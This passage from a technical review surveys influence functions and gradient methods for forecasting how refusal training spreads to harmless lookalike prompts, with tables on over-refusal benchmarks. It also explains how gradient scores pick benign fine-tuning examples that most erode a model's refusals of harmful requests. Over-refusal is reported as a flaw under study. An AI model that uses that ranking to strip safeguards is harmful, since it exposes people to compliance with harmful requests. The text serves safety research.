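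In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show that relative error and datamodeling score can rank methods differently. They used two methods, with the same amount of computation, to estimate the influence of 50,000 training images on 500 test images. The first method had a lower relative error in reproducing the table of influences (0.16 against 0.78), but the second had a higher datamodeling score (0.45 against 0.34). The relative error depends mostly on the test images that the training data affects most, so it is probably the better guide for a developer looking for the prompts that will change most.

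### From small models to language models

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of retraining without single examples. The two agreed closely for logistic regression on images of digits and fairly well for a small image network. The logistic regression result has held up because the estimates are reliable when the training error has a single minimum and the model reaches it, a condition deep networks do not meet. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that the estimates became unreliable in deeper networks and depended on training settings such as weight decay. More recent work has traced much of this fragility to the approximations used to compute the slopes.

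Bae and colleagues (2022) concluded that influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining. This response is how a finished model would change if someone altered the weight of one training example and adjusted the model a little, with penalties that keep its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to their current values. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, accordingly treat influence scores as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on a sentence, and they use retraining as a separate check. A safety fine-tune also adjusts a finished model, so in that respect the proximal Bregman response may be closer to what a developer needs than the effect of retraining from scratch. But it covers only a slight change in the weight of one example, while a fine-tune adds thousands of new examples.

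Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where the previous largest had 300 million. The inverse Hessian of such models is far too large to store, so they used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the activations that enter the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. It then corrects the eigenvalues of the result. In smaller models, EK-FAC's estimates matched the Bregman response about as well as those from iterative methods that need much more compute. This supports using EK-FAC to compute the response, but it does not show that EK-FAC or the response itself predicts the results of retraining. When Ilyas and Engstrom later tested EK-FAC by retraining,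 its datamodeling scores stayed below 0.4, and on a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model it did no better than chance.

The best-known negative result is in Li, Zhao and colleagues' *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They mixed 20 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers with harmless instructions, then used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. For each harmful answer that the fine-tuned model gave, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20. The three gradient methods were 82.5% to 95% accurate when half of the training data was harmful. When 8% was harmful, their accuracy was 0.1% to 7.3% on Llama and 10% to 21% on Mistral. Similarity between activations was at least 96% accurate in every mixture.

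This test assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones instead of measuring each example's influence. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, since Llama complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with 0.5% after training on harmless data alone. Labelling examples by topic also favours methods that detect topic. But the gradient methods did worse on Llama than random selection, which would have been right 8% of the time, so their errors were systematic. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples with very large gradients ranked highest for every prompt. Later work often divides each score by the size of the training gradient to prevent this.

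Li and colleagues gave three explanations: errors in the curvature estimate, uncertainty about whether the model had converged, and, most fundamentally, that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. Later work has largely confirmed that the approximations are poor, but it has weakened the claim that influence is the wrong quantity, at least for outputs measured as a loss.

### Two controlled evaluations from 2026

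In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to build a better ground truth for testing influence methods. They removed every training sentence that had a chosen linguistic property and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered as a group for these items, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

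The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One setting used four grammatical constructions, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") and words like "anymore" that need a negation. The other used facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers compared three estimators, all using compressed gradients scaled to the same length. GradSim is the gradient product without any curvature, TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations between the gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

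Results varied widely by property. For quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The share was at most 51% for question word order and for words that need a negation, 35% for facts, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim did worst on every property. A keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly, matched the best estimator on question word order, and did worse on the rest.

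A top-ranked sentence without the target property was not necessarily a mistake, since "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. The answer key is weaker for facts, because removing the sentences that linked the entities lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were clearly artefacts, and probably ranked highly because scaling the gradients gives too much weight to a single mention in a very short text.

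For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, the method worked only when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one, rather than by their influence on the correct version alone. The refusal margin is the same kind of difference, which is a reason to compute gradients for the margin instead of for the refusal text alone.

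Dai and colleagues tested whether removing the top-ranked sentences harms the model. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and used EK-FAC to pick the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then removed those 60,000 and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Including further controls and repeats, they retrained 270 models, using about 5,700 GPU-hours.

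Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test items. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on the others. For other phenomena of the same grammatical type, the average drop was 2.2 points.

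This is good evidence that gradient scores can find data that matters even when it doesn't look relevant. It also shows that a keyword search can do well when the correct answers are defined as sentences that have the property, but badly when they are defined by the effect of removing them. Dai and colleagues caution that their test does not show whether the scores predict the size of the effect. The scores were for a whole phenomenon, and the test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used to compute the scores. A developer forecasting over-refusal would need estimates for individual prompts that may be quite unlike the training data.

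### Methods that follow the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backward through every step of the training run, whereas standard influence functions use only the finished model. It starts with the gradient of the test output with respect to the final parameters. At each training step, in reverse order, it computes how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, then the gradient with respect to the parameters one step earlier. Adding up the contributions from all the steps gives the exact slope of the output with respect to each training example's weight, without a Hessian and without assuming that the model has converged.

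With 1% of the training data removed, the exact slopes had a datamodeling score of 0.96 for an image network, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, the score was 0.97. Chen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the MAGIC paper, later measured 0.91 for a similar image network with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. They also fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories and predicted its log-probability for the token after a new passage, with a score above 0.99 whether 1% or 5% was removed.

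These results depend on smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) modified the training procedure to make it smooth, then computed these effects for models with up to 2 billion parameters. Another remedy is to analyse only the training that follows the first few hundred steps. Safety fine-tunes may already be smooth enough because they start from a trained model, but a developer would have to check.

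The main obstacle is the amount of computation. For each test prompt, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, so 1,000 prompts would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this by running backward passes on weighted combinations of prompts. On 500 test passages, using 100 backward passes instead of 500 lowered the score for the story model from above 0.99 to 0.55.

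They also use a pass in the other direction, which carries one chosen change in the data forward through the run to the final parameters. This approximates the effect of that change on every prompt at once, which would suit a developer with one proposed change and thousands of prompts. But training on the changed data takes a similar amount of computation and gives the actual effect. Backward passes are more useful when there are many possible changes to the data and only a few prompts of interest.

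Both directions need a completed training run, so neither can forecast the effect of the first fine-tune. A developer who has already trained one version of a safety fine-tune could use them to predict the effect of small edits to its data.

### Tests that score the model's answers

The high scores above all measure predictions of losses or log-probabilities on fixed texts. Two 2026 papers retrained models on altered fine-tuning data and scored the answers the models wrote. The results were much worse, although both papers used EK-FAC instead of exact slopes.

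*From Reweighting to Rewriting* includes a test on refusals with OLMo2-7B. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on refusal and selected the top 2.5% or so, the bottom 2.5%, and a random set of the same size. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers. The table shows the safety scores, averaged over five benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks. With the data unchanged, the average was 0.805.

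| Change to the selected examples | Ranked as most favourable to refusal | Ranked as least favourable | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| Weight doubled | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered it slightly. These differences are small enough to be noise. Replacing the answers had larger effects. Attaching refusals to the prompts most favourable to refusal raised the average score by 0.044, while attaching the same kind of refusals to random prompts did not raise it.

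The replacement test is the closest of these to a safety fine-tune because it introduces new refusals. Its results suggest that gradients contain some information about which prompts will spread refusals furthest, even when they cannot predict the effect of deletion. Replacing answers with refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 0.516 to 0.252. Refusals spreading to harmless prompts may not fully explain this drop, because the score fell to the same value when the replacement answers were compliant.

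Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples with LoRA and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, validating the user's feelings and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked as most responsible for it, and retrained the model. For six of the seven, removing these examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, whichever ranking method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less.

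Unlike the other behaviours, refusal did not appear after training only on coding problems, but it did appear when the examples ranked as most responsible for it were added back. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already present in the starting model, as part of a general assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out. If so, refusal is a relatively good target for methods that add up the effects of individual examples. The best rankings for refusal came from two methods that do not use language model gradients: a language model that read each example, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations.

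Another test used a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Removal method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
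| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than activation similarity did, but left twice as many misaligned answers after retraining. The share of bad examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. A judge that reads the text can easily recognize the bad advice in this mixture, so the test provides little evidence about harmful effects from data that looks innocent.

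### Where the errors come from

Better computation removes error in the **curvature estimate** more completely than it removes the other errors, because methods that follow the training run don't use the estimate. Among methods that need less compute, a better estimate usually helps, as in the comparison of K-FAC with plain gradient products, but not always. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model, which rates answers for use in reinforcement learning, on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the 30% of examples that plain gradient products ranked as most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Removing the 30% ranked as most helpful with curvature reduced it only to 56%. Curvature seemed to help find harmful examples, but removing these improved accuracy by only 1.5%, which was within the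 margin of error.

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but language model fine-tunes typically stop after a few epochs, before reaching one. Computing influence along the actual training run removes this error too.

**Random seeds.** Two runs on the same data can give different models because of the data order or the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

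expected squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A forecast of the average outcome can predict the variance that the data causes, but not the random variance between runs. If the two are equal, even a perfect forecast of the average has a correlation of only 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging ten runs for each dataset raises this limit to 0.95. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing every source of randomness, which explains part of their high scores. A developer can also fix the seed, but then has to forecast the result of training with that particular seed.

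Adding up exact slopes does not account for redundant examples, because the sum is still a straight-line extrapolation. MAGIC's scores fall as the fraction of examples removed grows from 1% to 20%, and a safety forecast has to extrapolate further, across the whole dataset.

Exact slopes account for the features that the model learned during the training run they follow. A forecast made from the starting model cannot account for features learned during the fine-tune, even if its gradients are accurate, and simulating how the features change would amount to running the fine-tune.

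### What the tests support for safety fine-tunes

The story-model experiment by Chen and colleagues most closely resembles a safety fine-tune in form. It started from a trained model, used about as many examples as a typical refusal dataset, and measured the log-probability of one token, which is similar to a refusal margin computed from only the first token of the answer. The result supports using exact slopes to predict how small edits to an existing refusal dataset will change the margins of a few chosen prompts. It doesn't extend to prompts unlike the training data, because the test passages were the same kind of stories as the training examples.

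It is unclear whether exact slopes would also predict refusals in sampled answers. The tests with good results used exact slopes and measured losses, and the tests with poor results used EK-FAC and scored written answers, so either difference could be responsible. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways, but they also cite Grosse and colleagues' finding that the influential texts share fewer words with the prompt in larger models. Keyword search might therefore look better in tests on a 67-million-parameter model than it would be at full size.

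None of these works includes the test that a safety forecast most needs, which is to score every untrained prompt with the starting model, run the fine-tune, and correlate the scores with the measured changes across prompts. A single fine-tune gives a measured change for as many prompts as the developer tests, whereas Chen and colleagues trained 300 models for each removal fraction to compute their datamodeling scores, so compute does not explain the omission. Repeating the fine-tune with a few different seeds would show how much of the remaining error comes from random variation between runs, which no forecast could remove.

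## Kernel measurements of refusal training spreading to harmless prompts

Two groups have computed gradient overlaps for refusal training. Lu and colleagues, whose shortcuts for computing the kernel are described above, measured the coupling between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, then trained models to weaken it. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, used signed gradients of the refusal margin and compared forecast changes with measured ones for each prompt, but only for one training step at a time.

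### Refusals that rise together

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. After training, 72% to 95% of the models' answers to harmful prompts were safe. But the models also refused many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones: 21% to 34% of the 250 hand-written prompts in XSTest and 28% to 66% of those in OR-Bench, a larger set generated by a language model.

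Refusals of harmful prompts and of their harmless lookalikes rose together during training. In all three models, the refusal probability for the harmless prompt "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" rose and fell with that for a harmful prompt about "terminating people I don't like".

A strong coupling would produce this pattern, but so would a general drift towards refusing. In the smallest model, refusals became more likely even on ordinary prompts.

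### The kernel during refusal training

To look for the coupling directly, Lu and colleagues tracked the kernel between 25 harmful prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. For each pair, they divided the Frobenius norm of the first-token kernel by the affected prompt's norm with itself:

normalised coupling = ‖K(x′, x)‖ / ‖K(x′, x′)‖

The average coupling between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high from the start and stayed steady during training. The steadiness fits a weaker form of the fixed-kernel assumption, in which the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable even if the kernel itself does not. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) attributes this weaker form to Ren and Sutherland. The steadiness also agrees with the finding by Wang and colleagues that the kernel keeps its direction in other fine-tunes.

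The high average is harder to interpret than the stability. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes both came from XSTest, while the ordinary prompts came from the Alpaca instruction dataset, so some of the coupling may reflect XSTest prompts' similar length and style. The lookalikes were also more strongly coupled to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other, which Lu and colleagues attribute to an unexplained imperfection of pretraining. With 20 ordinary examples in the training mix for every refusal, those couplings should matter a great deal and presumably hold refusals down, but the norm is unsigned, so it can't show whether the refusals or the ordinary examples influence the lookalikes more.

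The normalisation can give a lookalike a high score just because the lookalike's own norm is small. Suppose a harmful prompt and a lookalike have a coupling of 2, and the harmful prompt's own norm is 8 while the lookalike's is 2. The normalised coupling is 2/2 = 1 for the effect on the lookalike, but 2/8 = 0.25 for the effect on the harmful prompt.

### Lowering the coupling before refusal training

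Lu and colleagues then added a short contrastive stage before refusal training. It uses 250 lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, and adjusts activations at a middle layer (layer 13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama). Training pulls the activations of two prompts of the same kind together if their cosine similarity is below 0.75, and pushes those of a harmful prompt and a lookalike apart if it is above 0.25. It does so more strongly the further the similarity is from its threshold. The stage changes only the layers up to the chosen one and takes less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for refusal training.

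They also offer a proof that pushing activations apart lowers the kernel, but one step is invalid. They show that A ≤ B and B ≥ C, then conclude that A ≤ C, which does not follow. The idea is still reasonable, because for a single weight matrix, the gradient overlap of two prompts equals the overlap of the activations entering the matrix multiplied by the overlap of the error signals coming back from the output. If the activations are at right angles, that matrix contributes no coupling between the prompts.

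In the experiment, the contrastive stage substantially reduced the average coupling between lookalikes and harmful prompts and changed the other couplings only slightly. The table compares plain refusal training with adding the XSTest lookalikes to the fine-tuning data and with running the contrastive stage first. The first three result columns give the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered. "Safe" is the percentage of safe answers to 938 harmful prompts, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and "quality" is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answers to the plainly trained model's.

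| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | Safe | MMLU | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | 73 | 72 | 75 | 72 | 59 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 75 | 69 | 76 | 77 | 59 | 50.1 |
| | Contrastive stage | 98 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 58 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 66 | 34 | 87 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 74 | 53 | 85 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| | Contrastive stage | 93 | 71 | 94 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
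| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 79 | 59 | 89 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 84 | 59 | 87 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| | Contrastive stage | 93 | 85 | 92 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

The XSTest results overstate the improvement because the contrastive stage trained on those prompts, but over-refusal also fell on the other benchmarks. Safety barely changed in the larger models and improved in the smallest. There was some loss of general ability. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and the two larger models gave somewhat worse answers.

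This is stronger evidence than the measured coupling alone. Lookalikes share words, topics and style with harmful prompts, and any of these could raise both the kernel and the refusal rate even if the kernel played no part in the spread. Here, the refusal training was the same with and without the contrastive stage, so the difference in over-refusal must come from what that stage changed. The comparison with added lookalikes also makes it unlikely that exposure to the XSTest prompts alone was responsible.

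However, the contrastive stage changed the activations as well as the kernel. The result would look the same if refusals spread to prompts with similar activations and gradients added nothing to the prediction. All 250 XSTest lookalikes were also in the contrastive data, including the 25 used to measure the drop in coupling. It is unknown whether the coupling also fell for the OR-Bench and OKTest prompts, where the improvement matters more.

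In a replication by Chen and colleagues on four models that already had safety training, the contrastive method beat ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 20 comparisons across five over-refusal benchmarks. The ordinary fine-tuning data included helpful answers to 100 lookalikes, which makes it a tougher baseline than plain refusal training. But Lu and colleagues had beaten a similar baseline on base models, so the benefit may depend on the starting model.

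### Is the contrastive stage feature learning?

When a model goes through a contrastive stage and then refusal training, a forecast from the original model's kernel would predict more over-refusal than actually occurs. A developer can avoid this error by computing the kernel between the two stages.

Whether the kernel stays stable is less clear when the refusal data itself teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. The tracked run paired harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with answers, but had no lookalikes with helpful answers. In the earlier three-parameter example, training on a harmful request and a lookalike together taught the model to use harmful intent. The tracked run may therefore be the easiest case for a stable kernel. Lu and colleagues did not report the kernel for the run with lookalikes added, although many developers now include such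 prompts.

### The gradients of refusals

Chen and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, training examples that pair harmful prompts with refusals have gradients pointing in similar directions. They stacked 200 of these gradients into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that capture the most squared length. These ten directions, whose span they called the refusal subspace, accounted for 78% of the total squared length in a space with more than a million dimensions.

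Much of this concentration comes from the refusals' wording. When Chen and colleagues attached the same refusals to harmless prompts, the top ten directions still held 57% of the squared length, compared with 29% when the harmless prompts had their own helpful answers. Subtracting each group's average gradient lowered the figures to 59% for harmful prompts with refusals, 32% for harmless prompts with refusals and 24% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. The harmful prompts therefore add to the concentration, but they may resemble each other in phrasing as well as intent.

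They also computed two gradients for each lookalike, one with a refusal as the target and one with the correct helpful answer. The gradients from harmful examples were closer to the refusal version. This would be expected if refusal training pulls lookalikes towards refusal, but the wording probably explains part of this result too, since the harmful-example gradients and the refusal gradients both raise the probability of an apology.

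### A signed forecast for each prompt

These two gradients give a forecast for the refusal margin. Let ḡ be the average training gradient over the harmful examples, and let g(refuse) and g(help) be the lookalike's gradients for the two answers. One step with learning rate η changes the margin by

Δm ≈ η (g(refuse) · ḡ − g(help) · ḡ)

This is the earlier one-step formula with the margin's gradient written as a difference. Suppose the two products are 0.6 and 0.4 for one lookalike. Both answers become more likely, but the refusal gains more, so the margin rises by 0.2η. If the products for a second lookalike are 0.6 and 0.7, the coupling is stronger overall but the margin falls by 0.1η. Ranking by an unsigned norm would wrongly put the second lookalike at greater risk.

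Chen and colleagues split the forecast into a part inside the refusal subspace, A, and a part outside it, R. If A is larger than the absolute value of R, a small enough step on harmful examples must raise the margin. They argue that this condition will usually hold because the average harmful gradient lies mostly inside the subspace. In three models, 82% to 89% of the gradient's squared length was inside the subspace, and the condition held for 70% to 84% of lookalikes.

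But R was not small in the same measurements. The median ratio of A to the size of R was only 1.16 to 1.25, so the part outside the subspace was typically about four-fifths as large as the part inside. The lookalike's gradients evidently have large components outside the subspace. A developer who wants a forecast should use the whole inner product, which takes no more gradients to compute.

To test the formula, they took 200 harmful prompts and 200 lookalikes that they had not used in training. After each of five epochs, they computed the forecast for every lookalike, took one plain gradient step on the harmful prompts, measured how much each margin changed, and restored the model. The Spearman correlation between forecast and measured changes was 0.24 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.35 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.37 for Gemma-7B-it.

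These correlations are surprisingly low. The test used current gradients to predict only the next step, rather than starting gradients to predict a whole fine-tune, and the formula should be almost exact for small steps. The steps may have been too large for a linear approximation. Alternatively, Chen and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits, and if they also used it for this test, rounding errors could hide a small change in the margin. Repeating the test with smaller steps would distinguish these explanations, because it would reduce the error from curvature but make rounding relatively worse.

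If rounding is the cause, a whole fine-tune might be easier to forecast than one step, because the changes are larger, but it will be harder if the cause is curvature. The reported correlation also pools prompts from all five checkpoints, so some of it could come from differences between epochs, which would not help a developer compare prompts.

### Removing the refusal component

Chen and colleagues used the subspace to change how a model learns from lookalikes. Their training set had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers. At each step, they removed the part of each lookalike's gradient that lay in the refusal subspace and left the other gradients unchanged.

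Removing part of a gradient that teaches the model to answer can help, because a helpful answer and a refusal to the same prompt share features, such as fluent English in an assistant's voice. A step along the removed part can raise the probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful answer. This was true for 70% to 76% of held-out lookalikes. For the rest, removing that part should do no good or some harm, at least to first order.

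The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered. One control run removed ten random directions instead of the refusal subspace, and the other removed the top ten directions from ordinary examples. The last row shows results for the projection combined with a contrastive loss like that of Lu and colleagues, applied during fine-tuning.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
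|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| Refusal directions removed | 92.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 |
| Random directions removed | 84.9 | 59.7 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary directions removed | 79.6 | 51.2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Refusal directions removed, plus contrastive loss | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 |

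Ordinary fine-tuning, the projection alone and the combination all kept safety at 95% to 96% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Halving the weight of the harmful examples instead raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard to 68.6% but lowered safety to 86%. One would expect this trade-off if the same gradients drive refusals on both kinds of prompt.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered the average refusal margin on lookalikes from 0.215 to −0.093. The projection had a modest additional effect, lowering it to −0.118. The condition for a pull from harmful examples held on most lookalikes, but the 100 helpful answers in this training mix outweighed that pull. A forecast that adds up only the harmful examples would have predicted the wrong direction for the average change.

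The random control is also puzzling. With ten random directions removed, compliance was two to six percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing them should have had almost no effect, because ten random directions in a space of more than a million dimensions contain less than one part in 100,000 of a typical gradient's squared length. Chance is an unlikely cause, since the standard deviation between random seeds was less than one point for ordinary fine-tuning. The drop is about the same size as the projection's gain, so until someone explains it, it is hard to know how much of that gain comes from removing the refusal directions.

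The same work casts doubt on restricting the kernel to the last few layers and the output head, the shortcut that Lu and colleagues describe. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a simple classifier told harmful prompts from lookalikes best at layer 13, with an ROC-AUC of 0.86, and much less well at layer 29, with 0.68. If other models follow the same pattern, the shortcut would cover the layers where the two kinds of prompt look most alike, and would overstate the coupling in a fine-tune that also trains the middle layers.

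### The wording of the refusal and the first token

The kernel norm that Lu and colleagues tracked depends on the prompts and the model, but not on the trained answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show how much those answers can matter. In each run, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and the same 256 harmful prompts, varying only the answers to the harmful prompts.

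| Trained answer to harmful prompts | XSTest lookalikes answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| Refusal alone | 48% |
| Refusal in 15 different wordings, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60% |
| Reasons alone | 71% |

The starting kernel between prompts is identical in all six runs, so its norm would give the same forecast for each. The full formula also includes the residual, so its forecasts could differ between runs. Dropping the refusal sentence reduced safety only slightly. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The result for the polite opening suggests that repetition helps a trained answer spread even when the repeated words don't refuse anything. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that shared refusals concentrate the gradients.

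Some evidence supports looking only at the first token of the answer. According to *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B Instruct starts its answers to harmful requests with "I" at an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. But that model had already been through safety training, and a forecast has to start from a model that may not yet have a standard way of refusing.

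The experiments by Kim and Kim also contain a direct counterexample. Training on answers that give reasons and then refuse led to 60% compliance on lookalike prompts, compared with 71% for answers that give only reasons. Both kinds of answer start in much the same way, so a calculation that stops at the first token would miss most of the difference between them.

Partial refusals cause a similar problem when researchers measure the outcome. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which tests a method for adjustable safety, counts them separately from full refusals. On 1,000 hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts, the method's model refused 30.1% outright and gave partial refusals to another 9.7%. The partial refusals had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals. The opening words of such a long answer may be a poor guide to how much help it contains.

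### Activation similarity as a simpler explanation

Xue and colleagues explain over-refusal without using gradients. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to associate refusal with everything in a harmful prompt, including harmless parts such as "Can you help me". They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from the training prompts, then to rewrite the cleaned prompts in three ways, each further from the original than the last. After fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 71% of the cleaned prompts, 71% of close paraphrases, 64% of versions with one detail dropped and 45% of loose rewrites.

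Distance from the training prompts therefore predicts the average refusal rate fairly well, and a developer can measure it without computing gradients. Xue and colleagues report activation similarity only as averages for refused and answered prompts, so their evidence is no more specific to individual prompts than the kernel averages are. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared their gradient measures with text or activation similarity as predictors of which lookalikes a model would refuse. Such a comparison would be most informative on prompts for which the measures give different predictions, such as a lookalike whose activations resemble those of a harmful prompt but whose refusal margin has a gradient nearly orthogonal to the training gradients.

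## Gradient scores for data that weakens refusals

A developer can also use the gradient product that forecasts a fine-tune's reach to rank training examples by how strongly each one pushes the model towards an unwanted answer, such as compliance with a harmful request. These rankings are useful for filtering training data, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals even if none of the instructions is harmful.

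### From an unwanted answer to the training data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, introduced this use of gradients for refusals. They average the gradients of the training error over a few harmful requests with compliant answers, g(comply), and over the same requests with refusals, g(refuse). Each harmless training example z then gets the score

score(z) = ∇L(z) · (g(comply) − g(refuse))

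The training error is the negative log-probability of the answer, so the difference in brackets is the average gradient of the refusal margin on those requests. By the one-step formula, a training step on z lowers the average margin by about the learning rate times the score. He and colleagues first scale the gradients to the same length, because the raw products tended to give short answers higher scores. After scaling, the scores no longer measure how far the margin falls.

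To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time from Alpaca or Dolly, two harmless instruction datasets. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the model fully complied with after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it complied with none.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5 | 53.3 |
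| Lowest gradient scores | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Highest scores, using g(comply) alone | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| Lowest scores, using g(comply) alone | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| Highest activation similarity to harmful examples | 71.0 | 31.8 |

The ranking works only if the score includes the refusals. With g(comply) alone, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones. The effect depends on whether the compliant answer or the refusal gains more, as in Chen and colleagues' signed forecast for over-refusal.

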